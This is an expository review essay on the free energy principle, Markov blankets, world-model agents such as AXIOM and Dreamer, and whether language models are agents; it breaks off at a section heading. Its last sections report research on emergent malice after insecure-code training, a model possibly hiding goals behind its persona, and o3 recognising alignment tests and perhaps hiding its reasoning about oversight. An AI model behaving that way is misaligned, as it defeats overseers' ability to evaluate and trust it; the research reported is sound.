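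Aguilera and colleagues' other objection is to the use of an average in step 5. The cars that pass a point on a two-way road may have an average velocity of zero even though every car is moving. Similarly, the average motion for a given blanket state leaves out how the system got there. For weakly linked systems that met the other conditions, the formula implied that the most likely outside state would hardly change, but it kept changing. The formula matched the system's actual behavior only if there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it.

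### The replies

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that earlier papers had been ambiguous about this motion, but argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted how surprise relates to free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, called the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. Sakthivadivel conceded that the usual form of the principle does not suit certain simple systems, and conjectured that a path-based version would work much more widely.

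A path is the whole history of a variable rather than its value at one moment. Using paths helps with the woman and her screen, because once we know everything the screen has shown, we can learn nothing more about the weather from her memory. A boundary that all influences have to cross can therefore be a blanket for histories even if it isn't one at any single moment. But this doesn't show that the inside holds accurate beliefs, because the screen would separate the woman from the weather just as well if she never looked at it.

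*On Bayesian mechanics* responds to the objection that Markov blankets are rare. It cites results for a broad class of random systems in which each variable interacts with only a few others. As these systems get larger, the probability that they have at least an approximate Markov blanket approaches one. The paper concludes that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets. If so, having one doesn't distinguish agents from other physical systems, such as clouds and ponds.

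### A statistical tool or a real boundary?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning with networks of variables. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. If we know the values of these, we can ignore the rest of the network when inferring the variable's value. In the wet pavement example, the blanket of "it rained" includes the wet pavement and the street cleaners, although the street cleaners are not a physical boundary around the rain.

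*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) calls blankets of this kind "Pearl blankets" and contrasts them with "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and the world. The paper argues that Pearl blankets have good support but can't settle philosophical questions, that Friston blankets could settle some but require strong extra assumptions, and that the literature mixes up the two.

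Both uses appear in the literature. *Multiscale integration* calls the blanket an "existential boundary" and identifies a cell's blanket with its membrane. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) claims that every living system has a blanket, with smaller blankets nested inside it. But according to *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, researchers use a blanket to "stipulatively individuate" a system, meaning they choose where it ends.

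Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but see a continuum between the two uses. That seems reasonable for a cell membrane, which is a physical barrier whatever statistics we use. It helps less with a blind man's cane or a phone full of reminders, where people disagree about whether the object is part of the agent.

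### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, gave the classic argument that control requires a model. A regulator's actions and the state of the system it regulates together produce an outcome, and the best regulator is the one that makes the outcomes most predictable. (A heater that always kept a room at exactly 50 degrees would therefore count as perfect.)

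Conant and Ashby argue that the best regulator of a system, if it has no needless complexity, is a model of that system in the sense that each state of the system leads to exactly one action. Suppose that in one state, a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. It could make outcomes more predictable by always producing the more common of the two, so it isn't the best regulator. The best one may still switch between actions that have the same outcome, but removing this needless complexity leaves one action for each state. Conant and Ashby conclude that a successful and efficient brain must form models of its environment.

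The theorem proves much less than the title suggests. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a regulator that merely copied the system's state would count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator can see that state perfectly. Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition covers even systems that don't use an internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that agents need one.

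### Beliefs that an observer attributes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that applies to every successful regulator, including one that can't fully observe its environment. The paper treats the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that interact in steps. An observer picks a "good set" of combined states, such as those with a comfortable room temperature. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a smaller set that the two machines never leave once in it.

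Take a thermostat that has to keep a room between 18 and 21 degrees. The heater warms the room by one degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater on if the room is at 19 or below, and off otherwise. These four combinations form a set that the system never leaves:

- heater on, room at 18 or 19;
- heater off, room at 20 or 21.

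An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 18 or 19, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks that the room is at 18 or 19 and heats it for one step expects 19 or 20. A reading of "above 19" then leaves only 20, which fits the new belief of "20 or 21". (The rule allows the agent to forget details, but not to rule out anything that is still possible.)

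The theorem is that every good regulator has such a reading, and that a system is a good regulator if it has such a reading in which the agent also believes that its goal is met. But the observer chooses the reading. In our example, the system also never leaves the smaller set "on at 19, off at 20", so an observer who starts from that set would say that the same thermostat always knows the exact temperature.

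The attributed model can also be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator of an open door, and because it has only one state, its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs change with every clue. They think most interesting systems are somewhere in between, but they don't yet have a measure of how far a system is from the doorstop. They see a resemblance to the free energy principle, though they don't know whether there is an exact connection.

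### Agents with many goals

An agent that has to be ready for many different tasks needs more than a trivial model. Suppose a nurse examines a patient and leaves the shortest possible note for the night doctor. A "yes" or "no" is enough if the doctor only has to decide whether to give an antibiotic. But if the doctor may face any of a hundred decisions that depend on how likely an infection is, the note has to contain that probability. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* proves a general version of this. A regulator that stores as little as possible, and still makes the best decision in a sufficiently varied set of tasks, must store the equivalent of its Bayesian posterior.

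*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that we can recover a world model from any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals. Suppose, for example, that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The experimenter gives the agent this goal: "Either press A and then have the door open on at most *k* of the next 100 pulls, or press B and then have it open on more than *k*." The button the agent presses shows which result is easier to get. If a good agent switches from B to A when *k* reaches 30, the door must open about 30% of the time.

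If *p* is the true probability, *n* the largest number of steps in the goals and δ the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *p* = 0.3 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.07 with goals of 101 steps and 0.007 with goals of 10,001 steps. The agent may still know little about very rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is good only at getting immediate results.

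This is stronger than the thermostat result, because the agent's choices determine the probabilities and an observer can't assign them at will. The experimenter can also set new goals, which gets around the problem that an agent's normal behaviour may contain no information about actions it never takes. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to decide. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would pass the test, even though no part of the table makes predictions.

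Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although the model recovered from an agent that acts at random is less accurate.

These theorems conflict less than their titles suggest, because they use "model" in different senses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" even among people who build such models.

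### Is the free energy principle any use?

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls the principle an "unfalsifiable tautology" and notes that its proponents agree. A tautology can still be useful. Every mathematical theorem follows from its assumptions, yet physicists constantly use Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities, because it saves them from repeating the proof for each problem. But Byrnes has yet to see a specific claim about how the brain works that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

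As a test, Byrnes proposes a quiz about a thermostat. What happens if its spring is sticky, or if the heater can come on only once an hour? What if two thermostats control one heater, which runs only when both call for heat? An engineer can answer the last question at once. If the two are in the same room and set to 18 and 20 degrees, the heater runs only below 18. Someone who thinks of the thermostats as predicting the temperature would first have to work out what the pair "predicts".

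Byrnes also objects to using the same word for a thermostat's "prediction" and a weather computer's forecast, since only the computer produces a signal designed to match a later one. Another complaint is that learning to predict and learning to act are different problems. The weather that follows a wrong forecast shows what the forecast should have been, but the outcome of a bad action doesn't show which action would have been better.

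In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Roman Leventov defends the principle as a general framework. Nobody knows how the first AI systems with general human-level abilities will work, so Leventov wants a vocabulary for goals and agency that fits any design. Control theory suits machines that engineers design part by part, but it is less suited to brains and neural networks, which grow or learn.

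Leventov's example of a specific success is DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which neurons in a dish controlled a simulated game of Pong. Brett Kagan and colleagues based it on active inference, and reported signs of learning within five minutes that didn't appear in the control conditions. The result is evidence about how neurons respond to feedback, but not for the free energy principle, which would have been just as true if the neurons had learned nothing.

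Leventov concedes that active inference is "merely inspired by" the principle. Even the path-based version of the principle concerns beliefs about what is happening now, but an agent that plans needs beliefs and preferences about the future, which active inference has to add as assumptions. Byrnes and Leventov therefore disagree mainly about whether a shared vocabulary is worth having. Byrnes has the better case on the narrower question of whether the principle helps predict what a particular system will do.

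### Drawing the line around a machine

Biehl and colleagues note that their criticisms don't affect models that simply assume an agent that minimises free energy. But the designer of such an agent still has to decide which variables belong to it, and the statistics don't determine that choice. The designer can instead start from the pattern of influences in the table and check whether any influence bypasses the sensors and actuators.

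Suppose a household robot keeps its notes in a file on a server. If the designer counts the file as part of the robot, the robot will trust it as its own memory. That works until somebody else edits the file, because the edit changes the robot's beliefs without passing through its senses. If other people can edit it, it is safer to treat the file as outside the robot, and to treat what the robot reads there as an observation that may be wrong.

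The robot's arm raises the same problem on the output side. If the designer defines the action as "the arm is up", the robot's model cannot represent a jammed arm. Defining the action as the signal to the motor makes the arm's position something the robot has to find out. But the designer can't always move the boundary between agent and environment far enough inward. Wyeth's robot, whose computer misbehaves near radiation, needs a model that includes its own malfunctions.

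## How are these world models built, and how well do they work?

After deciding which variables belong to the agent, the designer needs to give it a model. For a small active inference agent, the designer writes the whole model by hand as four tables of probabilities. Larger systems learn part of their model from data, though a person usually still chooses the goal.

### Four tables for a robot that fetches keys

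Suppose a robot has to find some keys, which are either in the kitchen or in the hall. The robot is in one of these rooms too, so there are four hidden states. The designer specifies:

- how states produce observations: the robot sees "keys" with probability 0.9 if it is in the same room as the keys, and with probability 0.1 if it isn't;
- how actions change states: "go to the kitchen" and "go to the hall" always work, and neither moves the keys;
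- which outcomes the robot prefers: "keys" has a probability of 0.95 and "no keys" 0.05;
- the starting beliefs: the robot is in the hall, and the keys are equally likely to be in either room.

Papers usually label these tables A, B, C and D. The designer writes only these tables, because the planning algorithm is the same for every task. If the robot looks round the hall and sees "no keys", its belief that the keys are in the kitchen rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It now expects to see the keys with probability 0.82 if it goes to the kitchen and 0.18 if it stays. The expected free energy is lower for going (0.43) than for staying (2.32), so the robot goes there.

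### Why the tables don't scale

Written out in full, this robot's tables hold 46 numbers. With ten rooms there are 100 states and ten actions, so the table for actions alone has 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 entries. The designer can cut this to 1,100 by giving the keys and the robot separate tables, but only if the designer knows in advance that the keys and the robot move independently. Observations are a worse problem, because even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels can look about 10³⁰ different ways, too many to list in a table. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially as the agent looks further ahead.

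An agent can learn the numbers in a table by counting. If it starts with one imaginary sighting of each outcome and then sees the keys in nine looks out of ten, it estimates the probability of seeing them as 10/12, or 0.83. The counts also measure how much it still has to learn. But counting only fills in a table whose rows and columns somebody has labelled, so the agent can't use it to discover that the world contains keys.

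Preferences are also harder to specify when a robot sees only pixels. With labelled observations, a designer can easily specify a preference for "keys", but a robot without labels needs a reward function, a picture of the goal or some other way to recognise success.

### Networks, messages and stacked models

A neural network can replace a table with a function that calculates the probabilities, so similar inputs get similar predictions without anyone having to list them. But an ordinary network doesn't measure how uncertain its predictions are, and an active inference agent needs that to calculate information gain. Nuijten and de Vries review the agents built this way and find that most of them leave out part of the theory. In 2018, Kai Ueltzhöffer trained a policy network on the free energy of past observations, without scoring plans by expected free energy. In 2021, Pietro Mazzaglia and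 colleagues used a picture of the goal as the preference but left out information gain. Other agents kept information gain but could choose only among a few discrete actions.

Message passing keeps the model explicit and reduces the computation needed to use it. The designer draws the model as a graph in which each variable connects only to the variables it directly affects. Each part of the graph then sends its neighbours a summary of what it implies about the variables they share. A chain of ten time steps with 100 possible states each has 10²⁰ possible sequences of states. Passing a summary from each step to the next takes only about 100,000 multiplications and gives the same answer as going through every sequence. In a graph with loops, the answer is approximate and the messages may never converge. The epistemic priors of Nuijten and colleagues make it possible to plan this way, although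 a person still has to draw the graph.

Friston and colleagues introduced renormalising generative models in *From pixels to planning* (2024). These models stack discrete models so that each level summarises the one below over a larger area and a longer time. In a video of 64 by 64 pixels, the lowest level might describe each of the 64 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels by one pattern from a list. The next level describes each group of four blocks by a single state, and so on until one state covers the whole picture. If each level also covers twice as much time, a state three levels up stands for a sequence of eight steps. An agent choosing among four such sequences compares four options, instead of the 65,536 plans it could make from four actions at each of eight steps.

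The algorithm builds these levels from data by adding a state whenever a new combination of states appears in the level below. The team demonstrated it on images, video, music and simple arcade games. A weakness of purely discrete models is that each state is only an entry in a list, with nothing to indicate that a ball in one place resembles a ball slightly to its left.

### AXIOM's assumption that the world is made of objects

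*AXIOM* (2025), from the AI company VERSES, describes an agent that also builds its model from data, but assumes that the world consists of objects that mostly move in simple ways. It uses four mixture models, which explain each piece of data by assigning it to one of several clusters:

- the slot model assigns every pixel to an object with a position, colour and size;
- the identity model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one car applies to all similar cars;
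- the transition model holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding left, each of which is a linear formula for the object's next state;
- the recurrent model predicts which motion and what reward will come next, based on the object's position and type, the nearest other object and the agent's action.

When new data arrive, AXIOM checks how well each cluster predicts them. If none does well enough, it creates a new cluster, so it can learn from a single event. Every 500 frames, it tries merging pairs of clusters in the recurrent model and keeps a merger if the predictions get no worse. For example, it may start with a separate cluster for each place where it missed the ball, and later merge them into one that covers the whole bottom edge of the screen. AXIOM uses no neural networks or gradient descent.

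To plan, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of 32 actions, scores each by its predicted reward plus 0.1 times its information gain, and carries out the first action of the best one. The game's reward therefore serves as the preference. The weight of 0.1, which the team set by hand, is equivalent to making the preferences ten times as strong and leaving the information gain unchanged.

### AXIOM against DreamerV3 and BBF

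The AXIOM team tested it on Gameworld 10k, a benchmark of ten games that they made with help from a large language model. Several resemble Pong, Breakout and other arcade classics. Single-coloured shapes move smoothly and occasionally collide, and the player gets +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game from the pixels.

The team compared AXIOM with two deep learning agents. BBF learns quickly without a world model, and DreamerV3 learns a neural world model. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs, and includes a version of AXIOM without information gain:

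| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

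AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better one in two, and came last in Cross and Drive. The paper says it did at least as well as both in every game, but the paper's reported averages contradict this. AXIOM's lead was largest in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely and collects things. The team gave the rivals 100,000 steps in these two games. In Hunt, BBF eventually matched AXIOM's performance after 10,000 steps, while DreamerV3 made no progress. In Gold, both improved but levelled off below AXIOM.

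AXIOM also has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million, and updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with DreamerV3's 221.

This is strong evidence that the right assumptions about objects speed up learning, but poor evidence for the part of AXIOM that comes from active inference. AXIOM's average was higher without information gain in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences are small. Early in learning, collisions are informative because the agent can't yet predict them, so an agent that seeks information gain keeps colliding and loses a point each time.

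In Cross, where the player has to get across a busy road, the agent without curiosity scored best because it stopped trying to cross after a few collisions and so lost few points. But it never learned to play. The team expects information gain to matter more in games that are hard to explore.

Merging clusters made a much bigger difference. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, because the agent had to learn about each part of the screen separately.

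The team also changed the colours of all the objects halfway through training. AXIOM often treated the recoloured objects as new types, and its score dropped before it recovered. Its variables have readable meanings, so the team could make it ignore colour when it identified objects. This removed the drop in games such as Explode, where shape is enough to tell the objects apart, but didn't help in Fruits, where rocks and fruit have the same shape. BBF's score didn't drop, perhaps because it had learned so little by then.

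The paper reports no tests on an established benchmark. The games suit AXIOM's assumptions, which the team acknowledges building in by hand. The team leaves Atari games and Minecraft to future work. The slot model in its present form would probably struggle with a photograph of a street, where a single object has many colours and no simple outline.

### Curiosity in a learned neural model

Nuijten and de Vries gave a better test of curiosity, with an agent that starts from a random neural network and plans with expected free energy. They kept the information gain easy to calculate by treating only the network's last layer as uncertain. The earlier layers turn the state and action into a list of 32 features, φ, and the last layer predicts the change in state as a weighted sum of them. For each dimension of the state, the information gain about these weights is

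½ ln(1 + φᵀSφ),

where S shrinks in the directions that the agent's data already cover. With a single feature that always equals 1 and their settings, S is 1/(1 + n) after n observations. The first observation is then worth 0.35 nats, the second 0.20, the tenth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.005. The formula leaves out any uncertainty about the features themselves.

The agent also learns how states produce observations, and gains information about that in a similar way. It plans at every step rather than using a learned policy. It simulates 16 possible futures, each 40 steps long, and calculates how a small change in each action would change the score. It adjusts the plan ten times in the direction that improves the score, then carries out the first action. Nuijten and de Vries gave it the reward function, from which it gets its preference prior, so it doesn't have to learn its preferences.

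They used four classic control problems: swinging a pendulum upright, driving a weak car out of a valley, raising the tip of a two-part arm (the acrobot) and swinging up a pole on a cart. The reward was the same everywhere except near the goal, so it gave no hint of where to go. Every method had ten episodes, or 3,000 to 5,000 steps, and ten runs. The table shows the share of the tenth episode that each method spent at the goal:

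| Problem | Full agent | Without information gain | PETS | PETS with a curiosity bonus | MBPO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 21% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 2% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 42% | 30% | 5% |

PETS is the planner from the first section, and MBPO trains a policy on short imagined runs of a learned model. SAC, which learns without a world model, reached 8% on the cart-pole and 0% on the rest.

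Without information gain, the agent never reached the goal in the tenth episode on the first three problems. No plan it could simulate reached the goal within 40 steps, so all plans looked equally good and the agent stayed near its start. On the acrobot, it had visited 0.2% of a grid of possible states by the tenth episode, compared with 17% for the full agent. On the cart-pole, random movements swing the light pole past upright in half of all episodes, so an agent can find the goal without seeking information.

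Curiosity was therefore decisive when the reward was hard to find. When the reward rose steadily towards the goal, the agent without information gain succeeded in every run on the pendulum and the cart-pole. PETS succeeded in six of ten runs on one task and seven of ten on the other. The difference between PETS and the full agent was not statistically significant.

The mountain car result means little because, in this version of the problem, a car that passes the hilltop gets stuck against the edge of the track, inside the goal area. Even a car driven at random spends 32% of its time there.

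Nuijten and de Vries changed their measure after seeing the results. They had planned to count successful runs, but random actions succeeded in most acrobot episodes. By the original count, the full agent succeeded in all ten runs on every problem, while PETS with a bonus succeeded in three on the pendulum, six on the mountain car, nine on the acrobot and three on the cart-pole. The two measures lead to much the same conclusions, except that the acrobot result is not significant by the original count.

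They also wrote their own versions of the problems and the rival methods, and gave PETS smaller networks than its inventors had used, to match the size of their own agent's networks. An independent comparison would therefore be useful.

The strength of the agent's preferences still determines how curious it is, but a wide range of settings worked. With the information gain at its normal weight, or at 0.3 or 0.1 times that weight, the agent succeeded in all six runs on each of the three problems. At ten times the normal weight, it succeeded in only four of six runs on the pendulum and two of six on the cart-pole, because it sometimes kept exploring instead of holding the goal. PETS needed a different bonus for each problem. Weights that worked well on the pendulum and the mountain car made it fail every time on the cart-pole.

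Each observation in these problems consists of two to six numbers, not an image. Nuijten and de Vries expect the right balance between preference and curiosity to shift on larger problems, because information gain grows with the number of dimensions and the preference doesn't. They call the work a proof of concept and don't compare the agent with any version of Dreamer.

### Dreamer and joint-embedding models

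Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, compresses each image into a latent state (a short list of numbers) and learns to predict how that state will change. It then trains a policy and a value function on imagined sequences. The value function estimates the reward that will come after an imagined sequence ends, so Dreamer can pursue goals far beyond the end of the sequence. Nuijten and de Vries's planner has no such estimate, and only curiosity guides it when the goal is more than 40 steps away.

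DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples, a task that takes thousands of steps and a long series of tools. Neither AXIOM nor the agent of Nuijten and de Vries has a published result on anything comparable, so there is no direct comparison on large tasks. Active inference does better on small problems with little data, either because the agent starts with suitable assumptions or because the reward is hard to find, but the tasks it has mastered are far smaller and less varied.

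Joint-embedding predictive models also predict in a latent space, but they don't learn to reconstruct the image. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and a predictor predicts the next vector from the current one and the action. Training has to stop the encoder from giving every image the same vector, because prediction would then be perfect but the vectors would carry no information about the images. To set a goal, a user supplies a picture of it, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted final vector is close to the picture's vector. If the planner uses squared distance, this is equivalent to a bell-shaped preference prior centred on the goal. These planners normally have no term for information gain. V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model from Meta, used this method to make robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories that its training data didn't include.

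### One network for predicting and acting

In *EgoAgent* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one transformer to predict both actions and observations, which makes it a joint model as defined in an earlier section. They trained it on video from head-mounted cameras and records of how the wearer's body moved. Given an image, the model predicts the movement that follows. It is then given the real movement and predicts a representation of the next image.

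The larger version of EgoAgent, with a billion parameters, picked out the correct next image 46% of the time, compared with 30% for DoRA, a model that only learns to represent images. DoRA doesn't receive the movements as input, so it had less information. EgoAgent also predicted the positions of the wearer's joints with an average error of 12.5 cm, compared with 13.3 cm for the best specialised method.

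Chen and colleagues then removed one training task at a time from a smaller version. When they stopped training it to predict movements, its accuracy on the next image fell from 37.8% to 34.9%. When they stopped training it to predict images, the error in its movements rose only from 14.5 to 14.7 cm. Training on movements alone gave the smallest error of these versions, 14.3 cm, though the predicted movements were less smooth. Learning to predict movements therefore helped the network predict images, but there is little sign that learning to predict images improved its movements.

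EgoAgent's "actions" are forecasts of what a person wearing a camera will do, and nobody has tested whether these forecasts can control a body. The one control test used a simulated three-fingered robot. Chen and colleagues froze EgoAgent, used it only to process the images, and trained a separate small network to choose the actions from 100 demonstrations. The robot moved a cube successfully 58% of the time, compared with 48% with DoRA. The result shows that EgoAgent's representation of images is useful, but the test didn't examine whether one network can both predict and act.

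### Why better prediction may not mean better control

Engineers usually judge a world model by its error on recordings not used in training. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) showed that this error can be almost useless for judging how well a planner will do with the model.

Suppose a planner compares three plans whose true costs are 2, 3 and 10. The training data contain many examples like the first two plans and none like the third. The model predicts costs of 2.1, 3.0 and 1.0. Its error on the recorded data is tiny, but the planner picks the third plan, whose true cost is 10. If the model had been wrong by the same amount in the other direction and predicted 19 for the third plan, the planner would have picked the first plan, which is the best one. Because a planner looks for the lowest predicted cost, it tends to pick plans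 whose costs the model underestimates.

You et al. prove that the chosen plan costs at most 2g more than the best one, where g is the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans that the planner considers. The chosen plan's true cost is at most g above its predicted cost. Its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's, which is at most g above the best plan's true cost. In the example, g is 9, so the chosen plan could cost up to 18 more than the best one, and it costs 8 more. The error on recordings doesn't limit g, because some plans lead to states that the recordings don't contain.

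They tested this with joint-embedding models on two simulated tasks, moving between two rooms and pushing a T-shaped block. Three models trained in the same way on the pushing task had similar prediction errors (0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103), but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all their runs, the rank correlation between prediction error and success was 0.024, which is practically zero. A measure of accuracy on the states that the planner reached had a correlation of 0.62 with success. In one training run, the version with the lowest error succeeded 90% of the time, while the version from one round earlier succeeded 98% of the time.

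With only three runs per condition, neither correlation is precise, and You et al. call for a larger replication. Choosing between models by the new measure also did no better than choosing by success rate. But the proof doesn't depend on the experiments, and it explains why a lower average error can't guarantee better plans.

Planning can fail even with a good model, because the planner also needs a sensible way to score predicted futures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* that a planner can choose the wrong actions even when its model contains the information the task needs. The usual score is the distance between two vectors, and details that matter for the task may hardly affect it. If a gripper has to close on a cup, for example, closing its fingers may change the vector less than a shadow does.

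*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) points out that a state can be close to the goal in latent space even when the agent can't get from one to the other in the steps available, for example because a wall lies between them. It also attributes some failures to training a model on short predictions and then using it to plan over long ones.

Planners often score the state at the end of a long plan but carry out only the first few actions before planning again. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the state at the end of those few actions instead fixed the poor results on the same two tasks that You and colleagues used. Some adequate models had therefore looked bad only because the planner scored the wrong state.

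You et al. suggest two ways to reduce the damage from a model's optimism: collecting data where the model is wrong, or penalizing plans that leave familiar states. Expected free energy does the opposite of the penalty, since it favors plans that go where the model is uncertain. That makes sense for an agent that can safely make mistakes and learn from them, as on the pendulum. The penalty is more useful for an agent that has only old recordings or could break something.

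Collecting more data helps only if the model can represent what the agent finds. Nuijten and de Vries also tried a cart-pole with walls close to the cart. Collisions with the walls made up 18% of the data but caused 62% of the error in the cart's predicted speed, because their model assumes smooth motion and can't represent a sudden stop. Their agent and all the other methods failed in every run.

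## Are language models agents of this kind?

A language model starts out purely as a predictor. In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers adjust it on a huge amount of existing text to lower its average surprise at each next token (a word or part of a word). To make it write, they draw a token from its prediction, add it to the text and repeat. This process matches the pure version of the joint-model agent in the first section, which has no planner. Researchers disagree about whether this process makes a language model an agent.

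### The simulator view

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as janus, argues that a language model doesn't pursue goals of its own. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a hunting wolf and a falling rock but have no goals. A language model can likewise continue a villain's speech, the reply of the hero who defeats him, or a weather report. The villain has goals, but the model will write his downfall if the story makes it likely. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

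The argument relies on the model never writing any of the text it has to predict during pretraining. Its forecasts can't change the next token, so training can reward it for forecasting better, but not for steering the text towards something easier to forecast.

In post-training, developers then turn the model into an assistant by reinforcing the responses they like. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that this mostly refines one character, the Assistant, and that users are talking to that character. As evidence, they cite experiments in which a model was trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests and then, in unrelated conversations, expressed a wish to harm people. A coding habit alone wouldn't explain this, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways too. The same training didn't have this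 effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because following an instruction isn't a sign of malice.

Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant character accounts for all the agency in the system. The model might simulate the character without having any goals of its own, or it might have its own goals and hide them behind the character.

### Outputs that come back as inputs

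In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued that language models already act, because their predictions change the world that their later training text comes from. People publish text the models write, carry out plans they suggest, feed their outputs into other software and pick up ideas from conversations with them. In active inference terms, the outputs are the active variables of a Markov blanket, and the training text is the sensory input.

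In 2023, the models lacked a way to perceive the effects of their outputs. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and most of the old one's effects never reached the new one's training data. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that language models fit active inference apart from this gap. Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues had argued that the difference goes deeper, because living things learn by acting with a purpose, which makes what they know meaningful to them in a way that a text predictor's knowledge is not. Kulveit and colleagues considered the difference a matter of degree, and expected most of it to disappear as the loop between acting and perceiving tightened.

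If one model acts and its successor perceives the result, the agent in this account is, unusually, a series of models. Each model has to resemble the previous one closely enough to recognise that model's behaviour as its own.

### How far has the loop closed?

Kulveit and colleagues expected the gap to close in three ways: developers would train new models on text from old ones, fine-tune models on conversations with users, or update a model continuously as people replied to it. They also mentioned weaker forms of feedback, such as web search and training in environments where the model's actions affect its reward. The table compares these with practice in late 2026 and also covers memory.

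| Feedback | Use in late 2026 | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Results within a run | Routine: agents run commands, read the results and try again, sometimes for days | What the model reads |
| Memory between runs | Common: saved notes return as input | What the model reads |
| Training on the model's own attempts | Standard | The model itself, to raise reward |
| Model-written text in the next model's training | Common, and often deliberate | The next model, mainly to lower surprise |
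| Training on users' conversations | Some developers do this | The next model, to lower surprise or raise reward |
| Continuous updating on users' replies | Not the usual practice for leading models | The model itself, all the time |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is an example of the slower routes. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Google pretrained it partly on user data and synthetic data. Its knowledge ends in January 2025, about a year before its release, so this loop is slow. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes another way one generation of models can influence the next, through what people write online about how current models behave.

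Language models therefore do perceive the results of their actions, but they mostly don't learn from them by reducing prediction error, as the theory requires. An agent can read an error message within seconds of acting, but its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Reinforcement learning does adjust the weights in response to the results of actions, but it rewards the model for passing a test or solving a problem, whether or not the model predicted the result. Prediction error drives learning mainly in the feedback loops that take months.

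### More self-awareness

Kulveit and colleagues predicted that tighter feedback would make models more self-aware. They imagine a person who sees only the feeds from dozens of security cameras and must work out which figure on the screens is them. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but waving a hand and watching for the figure that waves would work much better.

Some evidence fits this. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 model through reinforcement learning on capability tasks. The share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% at the start of training to 20.6% at the end, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model hadn't just started to call every test an alignment test.

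But working out who is grading it can also help a model earn reward, so the result doesn't show that feedback alone was responsible. What a model writes is also an imperfect measure of what it has worked out. In one test that gives the model a reason to falsify records, written reasoning about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of this training to 2.7% at o3's release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

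### Pressure to make the world easier to predict

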